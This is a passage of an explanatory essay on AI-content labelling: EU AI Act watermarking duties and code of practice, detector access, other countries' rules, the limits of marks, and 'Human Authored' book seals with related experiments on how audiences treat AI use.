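Companies had little time to study the official guidance. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), dated July 20, approved the content of a draft and stated that the guidelines would apply only after formal adoption, once every language version was ready. The duties took effect 13 days after the document's date. By November 5, the Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) described the guidelines as adopted and offered them in most EU languages.

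A voluntary code explains how to comply. The European Commission published the final version on June 10 (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). Authorities presume that signatories who follow the code comply with the Act, while other companies must show that their own methods work equally well. About 190 organizations had signed by the time of Anthropic's August announcement. The Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories of the part for developers.

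The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) summarizes the code's commitments. Developers must usually combine two marking techniques, because no single one is considered reliable enough. One is a signed record in the file's metadata, which is information stored with a picture or video but not part of it. The other is a watermark in the content itself. Plain text has no metadata, so it can carry only a watermark, and passages under 200 tokens don't need one. Developers may also keep logs of what their systems generate, or store compact "fingerprints" to compare with content they see later. Deployers can use the EU icon provided by the code or design their own label with the letters "AI" in capitals.

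National authorities handle most enforcement. The Commission's AI Office is responsible mainly when the same company provides both the model and the system built on it, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

For a large developer, the largest possible fine may be less than the gain from breaking the rule. In the example of two developers, if one ignored the duty while its rival complied, it would earn 25 more. If a fifth of its business is in the EU and the duty affects only that part, it would earn 5 more. Its total revenue would be about 104, so the largest possible fine would be about 3. But authorities can also order a company to comply, which would end the advantage. If an authority asks a well-known developer for its watermark detector, the developer can't easily hide that its text has no watermark.

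### Who can check the marks

The code requires developers to offer a way of detecting their marks, usually for free, and Wilson Sonsini lists ordinary users among those who should have access. Access to detectors for the two largest new text-marking schemes is much more restricted. OpenAI considers applications from researchers and expert organizations case by case, citing the risk of missed watermarks and false alarms. Anthropic's detector is in private preview for organizations such as regulators, media companies, fact-checkers and schools, and for some businesses that need to check their own output, according to *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. Anthropic considers this consistent with the code and plans to widen access.

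Most clients therefore can't use the watermark to check whether a freelance writer sent them text from ChatGPT or Claude. Pictures are easier to check. OpenAI runs a public website for verifying its images and audio, and Anthropic offers a free tool that reads the metadata in files Claude has made.

Each text detector also recognizes only its own developer's key, so someone who wants to know whether any AI wrote a passage would have to try them all. If ten detectors each wrongly flagged 1 percent of human passages, and their errors were unrelated, about 10 percent of human passages would set off at least one. The code requires signatories to make their detection systems work together by February 2, 2027, for example through a shared service. Such a service would save effort, but it would need stricter thresholds to keep false accusations rare, and would therefore miss more AI text.

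Anthropic says that detecting its watermark also doesn't show whether Claude wrote a text or heavily edited it. A translation by Claude is fully marked because Claude chose every word, so a Spanish scientist who writes a paper and has Claude translate it would get the same result as one who asked Claude to write the paper. Proofreading usually leaves too few changes to detect. Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Adding Text Watermarking In ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) quotes a report by The Verge that OpenAI says text watermarks can't measure a human's contribution or prove that a human wrote something.

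### How other laws divide the work

Chinese rules in force since September 2025 also place a duty on platforms. Developers must add both visible labels and hidden metadata, and people who post AI content must declare it. Platforms then check each file's metadata and label the content as AI-made if the metadata identifies it as such. If only the user declares AI use, the platform labels the content as possibly AI-made, and if the platform finds only traces of AI, it labels the content as suspected AI. Unlike a simple label, these grades show the audience how strong the evidence is.

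India adopted similar rules in February 2026, requiring companies that offer AI tools to mark and label synthetic content. Large social media platforms must ask users whether an upload is synthetic and use technical means to check the answer. Platforms can see what people upload but not how they made it, so they still depend on marks that survive in the file, users who answer honestly, or detectors that make errors.

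New York and Pennsylvania place the duty on advertisers, who know how they made an ad or can ask the agency that made it. New York's law applies to ads with AI-generated performers. Pennsylvania's takes effect on December 21, 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Pennsylvania will require labels on misleading AI ads, with $3,000 fines*). It requires a clear disclosure when AI content gives a false impression of the goods or services and the advertiser knew this or was reckless about it. Text, parody and anything evidently fictional are exempt. An honest ad with an AI-generated background needs no label, so the law mostly spares honest advertisers the penalty audiences impose for disclosing AI use. But an advertiser willing to mislead customers about a product may also be willing to omit the label, and a fine of at most $3,000 is small compared with the cost of a large campaign.

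### How much AI content carries a mark or label

Developers have made visible progress in marking AI output since the summer. By early December 2026, Anthropic had listed text watermarks for 19 Claude models, including many from before August. For six of the older models, the watermark may fail if a customer changes certain settings that control how the model picks words. OpenAI's images carry both signed metadata and Google's SynthID watermark. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) also lists Apple, Nvidia and ElevenLabs among Google's partners, which could make image marks easier to check than if each company used its own system.

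A mark in a file doesn't inform viewers unless a platform reads it and shows them a label. Platforms often failed to do this before the European duty began. In 2025 the publication Indicator posted AI-made images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and found correct labels on only about 30 percent of 516 posts. The audit provides only a baseline for judging the law, but repeating it in 2027 would show whether the code's two layers of marking help.

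YouTube has since begun to label AI videos automatically (Constantin, 2026, *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules*). Creators whose AI use the software detects no longer benefit from staying silent. However, the software can also mislabel the work of creators who used no AI, and these labels are hard to disprove.

Enforcement is too recent to show much about compliance. Authorities couldn't require marks from older systems, including many products people were already using, until December 2, 2026. To enforce the visible-label requirement, an authority would have to find unlabeled AI content and then show that no exemption applies. For text, this could mean checking a publisher's records to see whether an editor really reviewed an article. Wilson Sonsini notes that deployers who sign the code have to document how they label content, which gives authorities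 records they can check first.

### Honest users and deceivers

Critics of compulsory labels can argue that they burden honest people without stopping deceivers. Audiences penalize a company that labels its AI-written health advice, while a fraudster who fakes a politician's voice ignores the rule and may even seem more credible without a label.

Requiring developers to mark AI output partly answers this objection, because the marks don't depend on the deployer's honesty. The fraudster's fake leaves the AI system with a watermark, and a platform that checks for watermarks can label it. The developer has little reason to help hide the fake and faces a fine if it doesn't mark its output. The duty is therefore better placed on the developer than on a deployer whose income depends on not disclosing AI use.

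But the mark has to survive until someone checks it. OpenAI warns that uploads, format changes, resizing and screenshots can destroy metadata. Watermarks last longer in pictures, but paraphrasing can remove them from text. Under the code, developers commit to making marks as hard to remove as they can, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Still, someone could use ChatGPT to write an article and then a model that doesn't mark its output to reword it. Marking is therefore more likely to catch careless users and people who don't know about the watermark than people determined to deceive.

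Models with open weights, which anyone can download and run, are harder still to cover. The AI Act's marking duty applies to open-source systems too, and Google has released code for adding its text watermark to such models, according to InfoQ (2026). But this kind of watermark is added as software picks each word, and whoever runs a downloaded model controls that step and can leave the watermark out.

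Audiences can infer less from a missing mark because some AI models do not add one. Suppose that 60 of 100 texts are AI-written, all with models that add watermarks, and that detectors recognize 80 percent of these texts. That leaves 40 human texts and 12 AI texts without a detected mark, so 23 percent of this group is AI-written. If a third of the AI users switch to models without a watermark, 28 AI texts go undetected and the share rises to 41 percent. People who most want to hide their AI use have the strongest reason to switch, so a stricter duty for large developers could push more of them to models on which nobody can enforce marking.

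## Claims that no AI was used

A missing watermark doesn't prove that an author wrote without AI. Since 2025, thousands of authors who write without it have instead registered books for a "Human Authored" seal. If readers could rely on the seal, it would provide the proof required for unraveling.

### What the seal certifies

The Authors Guild, an American writers' organization, opened its certification program to members in January 2025 and in March 2026 to any author with a book published in the United States. Its *Human Authored FAQ* allows no more than a trivial amount of AI-generated text and explains how this limit applies to common uses of AI.

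| Use of AI | Can the book carry the seal? |
|---|---|
| Correcting spelling and grammar | Yes |
| Making an index or table of contents | Yes |
| Suggesting a title | Yes |
| Brainstorming or outlining at a very high level | Yes |
| Developing characters or plot | Outside the spirit of the program, even if no AI text remains |
| Rewriting full sentences | No |
| Making the cover art | No, although the seal covers only the text |

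The rules originally permitted brainstorming and outlining with AI without this limit. According to the Authors Guild's *Clarifications Regarding the Human Authored Certification Terms*, authors complained, and the Guild deleted both words from its definition because a detailed AI outline could replace much of a writer's creativity. Readers see only the seal, which doesn't show whether the author asked a chatbot for ideas.

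The Guild verifies each author's identity but doesn't examine manuscripts. Every author signs a license agreement promising that the text is human-written. The Guild charges non-members $10 per title and members nothing, and it limits authors to ten titles a year unless they get special permission. Each title gets a number that readers can look up in a public database. In Publishers Weekly (2026), the Guild's chief executive, Mary Rasenberger, argued that the fee and the steps involved are enough to deter scammers, who rarely "put a lot of effort into things".

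These measures probably deter people who mass-produce AI books, and the database exposes anyone who simply copies the logo. But they do little about an established author who passes the identity check and lies about using AI in a few chapters. Jane Friedman, who reports on the publishing business, worries more about such authors than about scammers. After talking to small presses, she guessed that the share of nonfiction works with some AI text was approaching 25 to 50 percent.

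The Guild replies that publishers also rely on signed promises, such as an author's promise that a book is original. But writers who are plagiarized can recognize their work and have a reason to sue, and no one is in that position when a chatbot wrote the passage.

An author who falsely certifies a book breaches the license, infringes the Guild's trademark and may commit consumer fraud. In a reply that Friedman published, Rasenberger put the possible liability at hundreds of thousands of dollars. If the seal earned a dishonest author an extra $1,000 and the liability were $200,000, even a 0.5 percent chance of paying it would cancel the gain. But the Guild would have to discover and prove the lie, and it knows of no reliable test for AI text. Rasenberger also expects any lawsuit to cost at least six figures, equal to 10,000 or more registration fees, so the Guild could afford to sue very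 few people.

### Checking the work itself

Daily AI News' *Really, you made this without AI?*, a copy of a report in The Verge, says that most of the services the reporter checked ask for more than a signature and have creators show sketches or written drafts to a human auditor.

Drafts can't prove that someone used no AI, but they make lying more work. An auditor can see whether a picture developed from rough lines, or whether a whole chapter appeared in a document's history at once. A faker can still generate the sketches or retype a chatbot's chapter sentence by sentence, and the file won't record what was on the faker's other screen. But the faker has to fabricate these drafts, while honest authors usually have theirs already. McGurk and Khachaturov's condition for a credible label depends on this kind of difference between honest and dishonest authors. The Guild's $10 fee doesn't create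 one, because both groups pay the same.

ProudlyHuman, an Australian company, mainly checks the finished text rather than years of drafts, which take an auditor a lot of time to go through. It charges $99 to certify a book (Schwartz, 2026, *My Certified Organic, Biodynamic, Wildcrafted, Cold-pressed, Unfiltered Novel*). According to the Reuters Institute, a journalism research center, authors sign a declaration, several AI detectors scan the text, and a human reviews unclear cases. Authors can appeal if the company refuses a certificate.

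ProudlyHuman's founders told Schwartz they were confident of being right 99 percent of the time. Outsiders can't test that figure because the founders keep their method secret so that people can't game it. A determined faker might still succeed. The journalist Alexios Mantzarlis built a set of 588 AI texts to exploit the weaknesses of the detector Pangram, which classed 86 percent of them as human, though a combination of detectors may be harder to fool.

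Books by People, a British company, certifies whole publishers. It reviews sample titles and editorial practices, and decided against using AI detectors because they make mistakes and are too easy to evade, according to Publishers Weekly (2025). Approved publishers pay an annual fee based on how many titles they publish (Books by People's *Become a Certified Publisher*). This spreads the cost over many books, but the stamp's reliability for any one book depends on whether an editor noticed any AI use by the author.

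### False denials and unproven accusations

Some people lie about using no AI. Writer Beware's *Dear Author, Are You Human?* describes a cover artist who falsely swore that their art involved no AI. It also describes a service that sells authors a seal for $50 a year if they pledge not to use AI-generated content.

Accusations of AI use are harder to settle. In 2026 the Japanese game publisher Square Enix revealed the cover of its *Kingdom Hearts Collection*, on which Donald Duck had three fingers on one hand and four on the other. Within hours, people accused the company of using AI. Square Enix said its own artists had made the cover without generative tools and that the errors were human mistakes, but nobody outside the company can tell whether that is true. According to Creative Bloq's *The Square Enix AI fiasco*, the company released three revised versions and people remained suspicious.

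Known cases probably make denials of AI use look less honest than they are. A confession or an incriminating file may expose a false denial, but artists who didn't use AI can seldom prove it, so few wrongful accusations are ever shown to be wrong.

Creative Bloq recommends that artists keep layered files, dated drafts and screen recordings. These records are most convincing if the artist can show that they existed before the accusation, when there was less reason to fake them. The Reuters Institute reports that some writers deliberately put typos in their work to make it look human.

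### How people treat an unverified denial

In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, Niszczota and Grützner (2026) tested whether people would give up their own money to punish AI users, and whether they would believe someone who reported using no AI. They first had 143 people in the UK count emojis in five pictures for 20 pence per correct answer. A few had no access to AI. The others could click a button to see a correct answer from a language model. The researchers recorded how often one group clicked the button, and asked another group to report how often they had clicked it.

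A further 491 people, chosen to represent the UK population, then received 40 pence each, which they could keep or spend on destroying other people's bonuses. Every penny they spent destroyed five pence, and they gained nothing from it. They made 13 decisions, and the researchers carried out one chosen at random. All the targets had earned the full bonus of £1, so differences in performance couldn't explain the punishment.

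| Tasks done with AI | Bonus destroyed when researchers had recorded AI use | Bonus destroyed when people reported it themselves |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.7% | 11.5% |
| One | 13.7% | 14.9% |
| Three | 24.6% | 23.8% |
| All five | 35.8% | 32.3% |

Participants spent an average of about 7 pence, or 18 percent of their money, to punish someone who had used AI for every task. They also destroyed about 10 percent of the bonuses of people who had no access to AI, so AI use wasn't the only motive. Participants who regularly used language models increased the punishment less as the other person's AI use rose.

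People who merely reported using no AI lost 1.8 pence more than people known to have used none. This difference was statistically significant in the main analysis, and Niszczota and Grützner attribute it to participants doubting the denials. The suspicion was mild. If participants thought that a liar would have used AI for all five tasks, and punished in proportion to the chance of a lie, the 1.8 pence difference implies that they put that chance at 7 percent. If they thought a liar would have used AI for only one task, the figure would be about 45 percent.

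Someone who had used AI for every task lost about 32 pence by admitting it, while someone who claimed to have used none lost less than 12, so a false denial would still have saved money. Honest people also lost a little by making an unverified denial.

The experiment can't show whether an honest person does better by denying AI use or by saying nothing, because nobody had the option of saying nothing. Participants also saw denials alongside admissions, which may have made them more suspicious than usual. In the earlier experiment with health posts, denying AI use did no better than saying nothing. The results may also depend on the task, because someone who uses AI to count emojis has skipped the only work they were paid to do.

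### Whether buyers pay more for human work

A human-authorship seal benefits an author only if readers prefer a book with it to an unlabeled one. Most research instead compares work labeled as human with work labeled as AI. *Beauty Is Human* reviews several experiments in which people liked the same paintings less when a label attributed them to AI. McGurk and Khachaturov cite auctions run by Mandel and Imas, in which even minimal AI involvement sharply lowered what people would pay for art. In a survey reported in *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9 percent of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work than for AI work, but they didn't have to pay anything.

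Buyers in a market with real payments showed no such preference. In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had people design simple computer games with an AI coding agent, and had an AI design others by itself. Buyers then stated how much they would pay to play a game instead of a basic version of it. They offered 6.8 cents more for the AI's games than for the people's when they didn't know who had designed them, and 6.0 cents more when they did. The 0.8-cent difference could easily be due to chance.

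Conlon and Schwardmann found that labeling a game as human-designed or AI-designed didn't change what buyers would pay, even though buyers couldn't already tell which was which. Those who saw no label gave the AI's games a 59 percent chance of being human-designed and the human ones 58 percent. However, even the human designers used AI to write the code, so this wasn't a test of a "no AI" claim. People may also care more about who wrote a novel than about who designed a game they play for a minute.

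Friedman points out that no studies show a higher market value for certified books. The best hint that they might have one is that Kickstarter projects whose creators opposed AI attracted more backers than projects that didn't mention it. Those creators offered only their word, but they may have attracted more backers because they ran better campaigns.

### When a missing seal would be informative

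By March 2026, more than 3,000 authors had certified 5,000 titles with the Guild. The Society of Authors launched a British version that month, and by September more than 1,400 authors had registered over 2,000 books (Dillon, *Human Authored*, 2026). The Writers' Union of Canada followed in late November, and close to 100 authors had registered by the next morning (The Book (and Bird) Room, *What “Human Authored” Means… to Humans*, 2026). The union has almost 3,000 members (Entangled Text, *Writers' Union of Canada opens Human Authored book labels*, 2026), so about 3 percent registered overnight.

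Suppose that a quarter of new books, the low end of Friedman's guess for nonfiction, contain AI text, and that nobody uses the seal dishonestly.

| Human authors who use the seal | Chance that a book without it contains AI text |
|---|---|
| None | 25% |
| 3% | 26% |
| Half | 40% |
| Two thirds | 50% |
| 90% | 77% |

When 3 percent of human authors use the seal, readers can infer almost nothing from its absence. Its absence begins to matter when about half of them use it, and the chance that a book without the seal contains AI text reaches 50 percent when two thirds do.

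Price is unlikely to prevent this. If the seal raised a book's income by 1 percent, the Guild's $10 fee would pay for itself on a book that earns $1,000. ProudlyHuman's $99 fee would do so only on a book that earns at least $9,900, so universal inspection would leave out many small authors.

Human authors also have other reasons not to use a seal. Some have never heard of these seals, and others may not know which to choose, since the BBC found at least eight competing labels, according to PetaPixel's *The Race to Find a Universal ‘No AI’ Logo is On* (2026). Careful authors may worry that an editor used AI on their text without telling them. Friedman thinks advertising one's humanity may look like weakness, which resembles the explanation for why some of Arizona's cleanest restaurants didn't post their grades. Readers who know about these reasons can't treat a missing seal as an admission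 of AI use.

Wider use would also make false certificates more tempting. If 90 percent of human authors used the seal and half of the AI users did too, about one in six books with the seal would contain AI text. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (Bichler and Gopal, 2026) models a similar problem for scientific journals. In the model, once a certifier endorses enough worthless papers, trust in it can collapse suddenly and stay low. Book seals could fail the same way, because honest authors have little reason to display a seal that readers no longer believe.

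A seal could become informative sooner in a small market where authors and readers know about it. Dillon reports that most of the Society of Authors members who met its staff at a British romance writers' conference in July had already registered their books, though members who stop to talk to staff probably aren't typical. Publishers in Austria rejected an "AI-free" sticker as unworkable and adopted a model contract that requires disclosure of AI use, according to Entangled Text. The Guild would also prefer labels on AI-generated books. Amazon already makes authors disclose AI content to the company, Rasenberger says, but doesn't show readers their answers.
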